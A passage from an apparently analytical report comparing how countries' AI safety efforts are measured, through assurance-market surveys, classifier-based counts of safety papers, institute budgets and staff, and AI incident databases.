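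In 2024 DSIT estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had in the previous five years, at about 18 per cent a year. The 2025 forecast of £18.8 billion requires growth of about 30 per cent a year and assumes that Britain removes barriers to the wide adoption of AI. That assumption makes the second forecast nearly three times the first. DSIT did not count the firms again between the two forecasts.

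DSIT also found that Britain's market was larger relative to GDP than those of the United States, Germany and France, which is plausible given Britain's large financial and professional services industries. However, "AI assurance" is largely a British term, and DSIT notes that the main American framework refers to "AI risk management". If Frontier used British terms to search for foreign firms, it would have missed some of them. A fair comparison would need a list of equivalent terms for each country, including terms in German and French, and a check of how many known firms a search with each list finds.

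### Commercial testing and safety

The survey's main advantage is that it covers work that rarely leads to a research paper. In October 2026, for example, the British Standards Institution launched a test for finished applications such as chatbots and summarisation tools. The test can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The customer receives the evaluation and may never publish it, but a business survey can still include the testing company, its staff and its revenue.

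The survey has the opposite gap, since it excludes the universities that write many of the papers. It also doesn't cover government testing, such as the publicly funded work of the UK AI Security Institute. Paper counts and business surveys therefore complement each other fairly well, with some overlap at AI developers that publish research and sell assurance.

Much of the assurance market has little to do with the severe risks that Concordia's reports focus on. The services include training, advice and bias audits, and DSIT found that most customers mainly wanted to protect their reputations. A review of a bank's lending model, for example, counts towards the £1.01 billion. The government has since announced an £11 million fund for new ways to assess highly capable systems, which suggests that it didn't expect the market to develop them quickly enough on its own.

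The survey can't establish whether any of the testing makes AI safer. DSIT admits that the quality of the services is unclear, and in *Going pro* (2025) the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum review in which 38 per cent of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic measures. An auditor may not get access to the model or its training data, and a customer can pay for a critical audit and then ignore it. Such audits still add to revenue and employment, just as an audit that prevents an accident does.

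Better evidence would come from tracking how many faults the testers found, how many the customer fixed, and how often the system failed after the audit. Comparing audited systems with unaudited ones would also help, but only if researchers adjusted for careful companies being more likely to buy audits and risky systems being more likely to need them. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, techUK asks the government to support monitoring of outcomes and to include AI in existing incident reporting systems. Researchers could start making the comparison by linking those incident reports to records of which systems had passed an audit.

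## Counting AI safety papers by country

Universities write many of the papers on AI safety, but DSIT left them out of its survey of assurance firms. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts AI safety papers for every country by the same method, whereas Concordia's dataset covers only China. ETO publishes the counts on a free website, the *Research Almanac*.

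The latest table from ETO covers 2019 to 2024. These are the first seven countries:

| Country | Articles | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |
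| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 |

ETO last updated the website on 11 August 2026, but the table still ends in 2024, and the American and Chinese figures haven't changed since March. ETO warns that its data for the last two years may be significantly incomplete, because publishers and databases take time to pass on their records.

### What ETO counts as AI safety

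ETO takes the articles from its Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles from five sources, including OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The same article often appears in several sources, so software compares titles, abstracts, reference lists and other details to remove duplicates. If an article's records have different years, as they may for a preprint and its published version, ETO uses the earliest.

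The Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, Chinese policies have made data on Chinese-language publications hard to obtain, so the corpus contains few of them. An article written in Chinese can still count if it has an English abstract and appears in one of the five sources.

ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. The definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the testing and monitoring of systems. It applies to any AI system, so a study of a small image classifier counts as much as a study of a leading chatbot.

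ETO deliberately made the definition broad, but it leaves out some work that other compilers would include, such as most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and all research agendas. The Singapore Consensus would not count, since it is a research agenda. Policy papers are also less likely to qualify, because they usually deal with the incentives of companies and governments rather than the systems themselves.

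### How the classifier labels an article

ETO's staff can't read every article in the corpus, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles by their text. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus gives the steps:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not.
2. Developers wrote 83 simple rules. Most looked for certain words, patterns or publication dates, and 14 checked whether an article belonged to a group of similar texts.
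3. Software combined the rules' results into provisional labels. It did this for the training articles, most of which came from 15,000 AI articles that nobody had read.
4. The developers trained a statistical model on the provisional labels and compared its output with the staff's own judgements.

An article counts only if a separate classifier has already identified it as AI research.

Measured against human labels, the classifier's precision was 73.1 per cent and its recall 79.8 per cent. Precision is the share of the articles it labels as safety that are about safety, and recall is the share of all safety articles that it finds. From 1,000 safety articles, it would find 798 and wrongly add about 294 others, for a total of 1,092. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, but they may not for each country. If German researchers wrote many papers on the reliability of factory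 software that the classifier wrongly labelled as AI safety, Germany's count would be too high.

Precision may also be lower across the whole corpus than in ETO's test. Some of the articles that staff labelled came from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety articles were probably much more common among them than in AI research generally. ETO's classifier labels roughly 200 of every 10,000 AI articles as safety. If it wrongly labels 1 in 200 of the articles that aren't about safety, about 50 of those 200 labels are mistakes, and if it wrongly labels 1 in 100, nearly half are.

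People also disagree about how to label some articles. Two researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed on 75 per cent. A better program could match one researcher's judgement more closely, but because the definition is so open to interpretation, a colleague might still disagree with a quarter of the results.

### Whole and fractional counting

ETO assigns an article to countries by the employers that the authors list on it, whatever the authors' nationality. It uses whole counting, which gives every country on an article one full credit. Fractional counting divides a single credit among the countries, either in proportion to their authors or equally. A paper by two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university would count as follows:

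| Method | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional, by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fractional, by country | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When many papers are joint, the counting method changes how far apart two countries appear. In a set of 100 papers, for example, 40 might have only American authors, 20 only Chinese authors, and 40 might be joint papers like the one above. Whole counting gives the United States 80 and China 60, a lead of a third. Dividing each paper by author gives them about 67 and 33, so the United States has twice as many.

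The counting method can reverse a ranking. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, lists 79 papers with a British author and 60 with a Chinese one, so Britain ranks ahead of China under whole counting. China ranks ahead when only first authors are counted, with 51 papers to Britain's 47. The order changes because British researchers more often joined papers led by someone abroad, and those papers count in full for Britain under whole counting.

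Whole counting measures how many safety articles a country's researchers helped write. Fractional counting is better for comparing how much work they did, though it assumes that each article's authors contributed equally.

### Articles without a country

The corpus doesn't record an employer for every author, and 28 per cent of the distinct organisations in it have no country listed. An article without this information stays in the world total but isn't counted for any country, so every country's share is too low.

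The problem seems to be large. ETO's shares imply a world total of roughly 56,000 safety articles for 2019 to 2024. The counts for the ten leading countries add up to only 31,796, which includes some joint articles more than once. That leaves at least about 24,000 articles, more than 40 per cent of the total, with no recorded author in any of the ten. Some come from South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands and other smaller producers, but these countries are unlikely to account for all of them.

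### Why the American share fell from 40 to 21 per cent

Missing countries help explain a striking change between ETO's first analysis, *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), and its update, *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025). In the table below, the world total for the latest period and the American article counts for the first two periods are estimates based on ETO's published shares.

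| Period | World total | US share | US articles | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

The United States' share appears to have fallen by nearly half over two updates. Neither China nor Europe gained the share that the United States lost, and Europe's fell from 19 to 18 per cent in the first update.

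In that first update, the total grew by 15,000 articles, but the American, Chinese and European counts together grew by only about 5,700. Roughly 9,000 of the extra articles therefore had no recorded author in any of the three. India, Canada, Australia and Japan can't have produced that many in one year, because the latest table gives them fewer than 6,000 over six years. Most of the extra articles probably had no recorded country, so much of the fall from 40 to 30 per cent may reflect gaps in the data.

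In the second update, unlike the first, the number of American articles itself fell, which growth elsewhere can't cause. The new period also replaced 2018 with 2024, a year in which American researchers published more, which should have raised the count. ETO had rebuilt its data between the two updates. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes the earlier corpus, which drew on six databases, including Clarivate's Web of Science. ETO explained in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* that it had removed Web of Science and so lost about 7 per cent of its publications, fairly evenly across regions. It had also introduced new software to match authors to organisations, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations but corrected others, so some countries' counts fell. ETO's log of major changes doesn't mention a new safety classifier.

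A rough calculation can separate the causes. The latest growth figure, 66 per cent over five years, is about 11 per cent a year, so moving the period forward by one year should have raised the American count from 13,500 to about 15,000. Subtracting 7 per cent for Web of Science leaves about 13,900, or 25 per cent of the new total. On this estimate, about five of the nine points lost in the second update come from faster growth in the rest of the total, including articles without a country, and the other four come from the corrected affiliations. The inputs are rounded, so the split could easily be off by a point or two.

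The ratio between two countries is more useful than either one's share, because articles not assigned to a country don't affect it unless they come disproportionately from one of the two. The United States had 3.3 times as many safety articles as China in the first edition, 2.5 times as many in the second and 1.7 times as many in the third. Some of that narrowing comes from the corrections, but the gap also narrowed within the latest version of the data, in which American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. If the American and Chinese totals each grew at a steady rate, the United States produced about 2,500 articles in 2024 and China about 2,100, which is proportionally closer than their six-year totals.

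### Citations

The Almanac tracks how often patents and other articles cite research on each topic. In the 2025 analysis, AI safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles generally.

American safety articles average 48.1 citations and Chinese ones 35.5, but the comparison is unfair to China because its output has grown fast, so more of its articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. A few famous papers also heavily influence the averages. About two-thirds of the citations to American safety articles go to a seventh of them.

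ETO has a second measure that largely avoids both problems. For each publication year, it identifies the 10 per cent of safety articles with the most citations, so a 2024 article competes only with others from 2024. Dividing each country's top-cited articles by its total gives a different picture:

| Country | Top-cited articles | Share of the country's own articles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,643 | 13.9% |
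| China | 916 | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 313 | 12.7% |
| Germany | 264 | 10.2% |
| Australia | 230 | 19.4% |
| India | 100 | 4.3% |

American and Chinese articles are almost equally likely to be in the most-cited tenth, so the large gap seen in average citations mostly disappears on this measure. The United States has more top-cited articles almost entirely because it publishes more articles. In most of these countries, more than 10 per cent of articles reach the top tenth, apparently because articles without a recorded country rarely receive many citations.

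Singapore publishes too few safety articles to make the top ten countries, so it has at most 931. But 165 of them are top-cited, more than India or Italy has. At least 17 per cent of Singapore's safety articles are therefore in the most-cited tenth, which Concordia's report on Singapore could have used as evidence for its claim about small states. Whole counting probably helps Singapore, because it gives the country full credit for work its researchers do with larger groups abroad.

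A citation doesn't show that a method made any system safer. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them, and a popular benchmark gets citations from everyone who uses it.

### ETO's count and Concordia's

ETO counted 6,772 Chinese articles over six years, or about 94 a month. Concordia reported nearly 15 a month from November 2023 to spring 2024. The gap is wider when the periods match. If ETO's count grew steadily, it would be about 177 a month for 2024, about ten times Concordia's average of 18 for that year.

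Classifier errors can't explain a gap this large. Even if a quarter of ETO's articles were misclassified, more than 130 a month would remain. Missing affiliations make ETO's Chinese count too low, so correcting for them would widen the gap.

The main reason is that Concordia counts only papers on frontier models. ETO also counts research on explaining medical-image classifiers, reducing bias in credit scoring and keeping self-driving cars reliable in fog. For example, Robert Bosch, the German car-parts maker, is eighth on ETO's list of the most active companies, with 93 articles. Anthropic, which publishes much of its safety research on its own website, isn't in the top ten.

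Concordia and ETO also assign papers to China differently. Concordia requires a substantial Chinese contribution, while ETO requires only one author at a Chinese organisation.

Concordia's smaller number, 18 a month for China, looks reasonable next to another narrow count. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified papers from ten leading conferences and found 580 in 2024 on the safety of highly capable systems, or about 48 a month worldwide. Concordia's count includes preprints that never reached such a conference, so the two counts are at least on the same scale.

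Anyone with some programming skill could test this explanation using CSET's downloadable classifier labels for the articles in OpenAlex, a free database of publications. According to ETO's *Documentation* for this dataset, one label marks AI safety and another marks large language models. A researcher could count the Chinese articles from 2024 that have both labels. If the count came close to 18 a month, the frontier filter would explain nearly the whole gap. If it stayed near 100, Concordia would probably be missing many papers.

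### Is safety 2 per cent of AI research?

ETO estimated in both of its analyses that safety makes up about 2 per cent of AI research. The percentage depends on which papers count as safety research and which are included in the total.

Silva's study allows a partial test. It mainly examines how rarely safety research deals with racism, and to do so it used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. A second model agreed with 98 per cent of the decisions about which papers to keep as possible safety or ethics research, but with only 85 per cent of the decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main aim.

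Silva defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Fairness and privacy went into a separate ethics category. The results vary enormously:

| What counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO's broad definition, all English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| Silva's narrow definition, ten conferences | 2020–2023 | 0.9% |
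| Silva's narrow definition, ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| Silva's safety and ethics papers together | 2025 | 12.4% |
| Only control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk | 2020–2025 | 0.04% |

As expected, the narrow definition gives a smaller share than ETO's in the years when both have data. By 2025 it gives a share three times as large, probably because of both rapid growth and the choice of conferences. ETO divides by all AI research, including areas where safety papers are rare, such as using AI to predict crop yields or read X-rays, while Silva divides by papers at the field's most competitive conferences, where researchers took up the safety of language models quickly.

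The last row covers the dangers that get the most attention in public debate about AI catastrophe. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about one of them. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers in Silva's count dealt with interpretability, red teaming or alignment training. Much of that work may help to prevent catastrophes, so 0.04 per cent understates the amount of relevant research. The count also leaves out workshops, journals and company reports.

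ETO's 2 per cent is therefore a fair estimate for its broad definition up to 2023, but a poor one for today. Silva gives no country figures, so the study can't show whether the growth since then came mostly from the United States, China or neither.

### Other country counts

Recent counts of papers on related subjects disagree about which country leads. *Whose fairness?* reports that 48.7 per cent of papers on AI bias had an American first author and about 7 per cent had a Chinese one. Racial discrimination is a prominent political subject in the United States, so a large American share of bias research is unsurprising. The figure does not measure the American share of safety research in general.

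Stanford University's AI Index counted 812 Chinese and 394 American papers on "responsible AI" at selected conferences in 2025, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. A year earlier, the United States led by 788 to 322. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines responsible AI even more broadly than ETO defines safety, with privacy and environmental sustainability among its dimensions.

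This is a large reversal for one year, and a change in the choice of conferences, the search terms or the data on authors' employers could have caused part of the American drop. The American count fell by exactly half, while the number of papers at the ten conferences in Silva's study rose by 39 per cent and the number on safety more than doubled. American researchers are unlikely to have cut their work on the subject so sharply just as it was growing fastest. Some of China's rise is probably real, since it fits the growth in both ETO's and Concordia's figures.

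China has a much larger share of AI research as a whole than of the safety research in ETO's table. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that China produced 35.9 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the United States 12 per cent. In ETO's safety table, China has 12 per cent and the United States 21 per cent. Part of the contrast may come from the different years and sources. But within its own corpus, where the same rules apply to both subjects, ETO also found that authors at Chinese organisations were less common in safety research than in AI research overall.

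The lack of Chinese-language articles lowers China's count for both AI safety and other AI topics, so it doesn't necessarily undermine that finding. It would skew the comparison if Chinese researchers published a larger share of their safety work in Chinese than of their other AI work. That is possible for work on content rules and national standards, whose main readers are Chinese companies and regulators. Counting papers on both subjects in a sample of Chinese-language journals would show how much the English-only count misses.

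## Comparing public money and staff for AI safety

Budgets and staff numbers measure what a government puts into AI safety, including work that paper counts miss because it never becomes a paper, such as testing a model before its release. National AI safety institutes are the easiest to compare because each is one body with a fairly clear purpose, while money for university research comes from many programmes. But even for a single institute, one published budget figure can be 50% larger than another.

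### Staff

In its March 2026 report, J-AISI compared its size with that of three foreign bodies. The last column below divides the report's figures by populations of about 69 million for Britain, 340 million for the United States, 450 million for the EU and 123 million for Japan.

| Body | Staff | Staff per million residents |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about 200 | 2.9 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | about 60 | 0.18 |
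| EU AI Office | about 60 | 0.13 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | about 30 | 0.24 |

Japan has half as many staff as the United States but more per resident. The total probably matters more, because every institute has roughly the same leading models to test, whatever its country's population.

J-AISI gives no source for the foreign figures. Its own figure includes part-time staff, and it doesn't say whether the foreign figures do. If ten of its 30 people worked half-time, it would have the equivalent of 25 full-time staff.

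Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, also gives the British institute more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which is some independent support for the ratio between the two. The EU figure is harder to interpret because some of the 60 people may work on AI law or on promoting the use of AI rather than on model safety.

The American figure may already be out of date. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. They are only 5 per cent of the centre's 60 staff, but anyone compiling the figures would have to decide whether to keep counting them there.

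In December 2025, the Japanese government planned to double J-AISI's staff immediately, which would match the American figure. J-AISI still had about 30 people three months later, so a table of current staff should use 30.

### The American budget

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most budget documents use the older name, or CAISI for short.

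*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by members of Congress, sets out CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. Each sum includes the next, so adding them would count CAISI's money three times.

The largest sum also overstates NIST's own resources. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), about $663 million of it was for projects Congress had chosen, many of them outside NIST.

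CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But Gates and Szakal, who work at NIST, use $11 million as the baseline for next year's request, and the think tank IFP puts CAISI's operational budget at $15 million. The higher figures may include money from other NIST programmes. For comparisons between countries, $10 million is the safest choice because Congress set it, but it could be too low.

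Several larger sums are also in circulation, and none of them is money that CAISI has received:

| Sum | What it is |
|---|---|
| $20 million a year | Amount in a House bill that would write CAISI into law |
| $28 million | President's request for the 2027 fiscal year |
| At least $84 million a year | IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs for its tasks |
| About $100 million a year | Estimate of the eventual need by Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor |

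The House science committee backed the bill unanimously. Obernolte proposed raising the bill's $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Even if the bill became law, Congress would normally have to provide the money in a separate spending act.

The president's request had not become law either. The 2027 fiscal year began in October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on 12 November. A survey published that month could accurately report that the president had requested an increase of about 155 per cent in CAISI's budget, but not that the budget had risen.

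NIST's total budget would be a poor substitute for CAISI's. The president asked for a large increase for CAISI, but in the same request proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by 14 per cent, from $844 million to $729 million. Anyone who used the total to track American work on AI safety would record a cut that year.

### The British budget

American journalists have mostly reported the British institute's yearly budget as a ratio to CAISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million (£60 million). Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding, which would be less than £45 million if CAISI had $10 million.

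The two ratios agree much better if Transformer used IFP's figure of $15 million for CAISI, because six times $15 million is about £67 million. A British budget of £60 million to £67 million would fit both ratios. A reader who saw only the ratios might conclude that the British budget grew by a third between July and November.

The extra money may buy better testing. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is some evidence of better testing, but companies choose which findings to publish, and CAISI may report others privately.

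On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British government announced a package of AI measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The AI Security Institute will receive an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't give the number of years the money covers.

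Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists other measures that a compiler might include. The total depends on where the compiler stops:

| Measures included | Running total |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (£120 million) | £120 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit (£40 million) | £160 million |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative (£165 million) | £325 million |
| Stronger cyber defences (£154 million) | £479 million |
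| AI companies' model credits (up to £200 million) | £679 million |

The second total, £160 million, is the closest to spending on AI safety. The new agentic unit clearly belongs in it, because the unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The biosecurity money belongs only in part, because £65 million of it pays for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures that would be useful even if AI didn't exist. Much of the cyber money pays for using AI to defend computer systems, which doesn't necessarily make the AI itself safer.

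The credits in the last row aren't public money. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide them to support the biosecurity initiative. A credit lets someone use a company's models without paying, up to a certain value at the company's own prices. If running a model cost the company a quarter of what it charged, £200 million in credits would cost it £50 million. Researchers might not use all the credits, and they can't use them to pay salaries. A fair table would list computing access separately and show how much was used.

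The institute's budget will also be harder to track over time because the government has reorganised its departments. Computer Weekly reported that the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Anyone who checked only the accounts of its old department, DSIT, would see the budget disappear, even if it had grown.

### From headline sums to spending per head

A reader who puts the latest British headline next to the American budget would compare £120 million with $10 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the British sum to $161 million, which makes it 16 times the American one. But the British sum is an increase and may cover several years, while the American sum is a whole budget for one year. Making them comparable takes three steps:

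1. Turn the increase into a yearly amount. If it covers four years, which is only an assumption, it adds about $40 million a year.
2. Add the existing budget. The Associated Press's ratio implies about $80 million, so the new total would be about $120 million a year.
3. Divide by the population.

| | Yearly budget | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million | $0.03 |
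| Britain before the increase | $80 million | $1.16 |
| Britain, increase spread over four years | $120 million | $1.74 |
| Britain, whole increase in one year | $241 million | $3.49 |

The result for Britain doubles if the government spends the £120 million in one year instead of four. Either way, Britain spends far more per resident than the United States.

The gap is much smaller per member of staff. Based on J-AISI's staff figures and the budgets before the increase, Britain spends about $400,000 a year per staff member and the United States about $167,000, a ratio of 2.4. Britain spends eight times as much in total and about 40 times as much per resident, so a report that gave only one of these ratios could make the difference look modest or enormous.

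The American figure per staff member is surprisingly low for a body that hires AI specialists and needs computing power to test models. Some of the 60 people may be on other organisations' payrolls, or IFP's higher budget figure of $15 million may be more accurate, which would give CAISI $250,000 per person. Britain's $400,000 per person probably includes grants to outside researchers, so it doesn't show what the institute spends on its own staff.

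Exchange rates add a smaller error. If the pound fell by a tenth against the dollar, the British budget would look a tenth smaller in dollars, although the institute could still pay the same number of people in London.

### Research grants and philanthropy

The British AI Security Institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. One of its programmes is a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund will support at least 25 projects if it awards all the money. The £5 million is probably part of the £15 million, and both may come from the institute's own budget, so adding the fund, the grants and the budget together could count the same money up to three times.

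Safety research is harder to find when it isn't labelled as safety. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI from 2026 to 2030, or £400 million a year, and plans further AI spending in the rest of its budget. Its AI strategy includes explainable AI, much of which ETO would count as safety, and systems that keep a person involved in decisions.

The shares of papers in the previous section give a rough idea of how much of the £400 million might go to safety. ETO's 2 per cent would give £8 million a year, and Silva's 12.4 per cent for safety and ethics together would give about £50 million. Both estimates assume that a safety paper costs as much as any other AI paper and that UKRI's choices resemble those of researchers worldwide. Searching UKRI's grant descriptions for safety terms, as the OECD did for AI in general, would give a better estimate.

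In the United States, the same problem arises within a single agency. NIST divides its AI work, which includes testing, guidelines and standards, between CAISI and its Information Technology Laboratory (NIST, 2026). NIST's safety spending is therefore at least CAISI's $10 million and at most roughly the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. Neither figure includes research grants from other federal agencies.

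Philanthropy is difficult to assign to a country because donors often fund work abroad or join international programmes. One such programme, the Alignment Project, offers funding and computing power for research on keeping AI systems within human control. In an article for the news site DIGIT, Elizabeth Greenberg quotes Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, as saying that the project brings together governments, companies, philanthropists and investors.

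Suppose an American foundation gave the project £1 million and the project awarded it to a university in Canada. One survey could correctly record it as American philanthropy, another as British grant funding and a third as Canadian research income. But an international total that combined the three surveys would count the same £1 million three times. Recording the donor, the organisation that awards the money and the researchers who receive it would prevent this and also separate private gifts from public spending.

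### Chinese funding

China's spending on AI safety is even harder to trace. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 covered AI safety funding and a new safety department at ByteDance. But the department adds to safety spending only if ByteDance hires people or pays for new work, and it may just combine existing teams.

The method that works for Britain and the United States fails for the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no budget or staff of its own. Entering zero would ignore its members' safety work, but the full budgets of members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory also cover much other work.

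Staff numbers have the same weakness. A professor at Tsinghua might spend one day a week on the association's work and the rest on teaching and other research. Counting the professor as full-time staff would overstate the effort fivefold.

Concordia's list of safety papers could be used to find out which public bodies in China pay for safety research. Researchers usually acknowledge the grants that supported a paper, so someone could record which funders appear most often and look up the size of those grants. This would miss company money and any grants that researchers didn't mention. It would also overstate the cost of safety research, because one large grant may pay for dozens of papers on other subjects.

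### Proposals for a minimum share

Some experts want governments or companies to spend a minimum share of their AI budgets on safety. The 2024 edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* describes Chinese proposals ranging from 10 to 20 per cent of budgets or staff. Unlike a fixed sum, a percentage would raise safety spending if spending on more capable models kept rising.

To show that it meets such a target, a country needs figures for its spending on AI safety and on AI as a whole. Both figures depend on what the compiler counts. In the United States, CAISI's budget is 18 per cent of NIST's AI funding, which falls within the proposed range. But NIST is only one agency, and some of its other AI work may also concern safety.

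The share of Britain's public AI funding that goes to safety depends heavily on what is counted as safety. UKRI's AI funding and the AI Security Institute's existing budget total about £460 million a year. If only the institute's roughly £60 million counts, the share is 13 per cent, enough to meet a 10 per cent target.

Including company spending would greatly change the result. Suppose companies spent another £4 billion a year on AI research in Britain. If 1 per cent of that went to safety, safety's share of national AI research spending would be about 2 per cent, and if 10 per cent did, it would be just over 10 per cent. Companies rarely publish this percentage, so the government couldn't tell which was true.

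The definition of research also matters, because the OECD's definition excludes routine testing. If half of the British institute's spending went on routine tests, only £30 million would count as research. The share of public AI research money spent on safety would then fall from 13 to 7 per cent, below the target, without any change in the institute's work.

No country's published figures are yet enough to settle these questions. Governments could start by using one written definition to mark safety projects when they award grants, and to ask companies about safety work in surveys of research spending. International comparisons would also require countries to use the same definition.

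A binding target would reward organisations for relabelling existing work as safety research. A company could reclassify its work on making a chatbot more accurate, and a ministry could do the same with a grant for reliable factory software. To enforce a legal minimum, regulators would have to check many claims like Ant Group's about its ethics staff, and they would need access to project records.

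## Counting AI incidents by country

Report compilers mostly rely on two public sources to count AI incidents. In the AI Incident Database, people submit cases and editors check them, while in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, software finds cases in the news. Both are useful for learning about individual failures, but counting incidents by country requires rules for deciding which events to include and where and when each one happened, and the two sources follow different rules.

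### The AI Incident Database

People submit news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database through an online form. An editor checks whether the event is already in the database and, if not, writes a short record of it. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database held more than 750 incidents based on over 3,000 documents by September 2024, or about four per incident.

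The threshold for harm is fairly low. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to accept a specific event in which an AI system played an important part and someone suffered harm or nearly did. An unjustified account suspension or a court filing that a lawyer later corrected can qualify. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. If a company's AI programme exposes staff records because of an ordinary access-control mistake, they exclude the event.

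A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors record a case where a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because its own safeguard worked.

Editors add later articles about an event, and any lawsuits or investigations that follow, to the existing record. They can also treat a new event as a variant of an old one if the same system caused similar harm in a similar way. These rules prevent a widely reported accident from being counted repeatedly, but editors still have to use judgement. They may record a scam campaign as one incident, record one victim's case separately, or do both. Stanford HAI describes how fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans to send him money. One compiler could count that as a single Chinese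 incident, while another could count each documented victim.

The fields that Atherton and McGregor describe don't include country. A record names the system, its developer, its deployer (whoever put it to use) and the harmed parties. Anyone looking for Australian incidents has to search the text or the names, and can easily miss some. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists a phishing campaign that impersonated the country's welfare services. The page omits another incident in the database, a 2025 privacy case involving ChatGPT and applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales, because the harmed parties in that record include the state government but not the national one.

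Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries and prominent companies, besides having the usual bias towards English-language news. Countries that put court records online probably also have more entries about lawyers who cited invented cases. The editors warn against using the counts to compare countries' safety without a measure of exposure, such as how much each country uses AI.

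### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor doesn't depend on submissions. Its software runs daily, in steps set out in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups on AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
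3. The models then classify each article separately. If most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model reads three articles from different outlets and writes a title, a summary and other details, including the country where the event occurred.
5. The software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

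An incident is an event that has led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so a total that includes hazards includes events that have not caused any.

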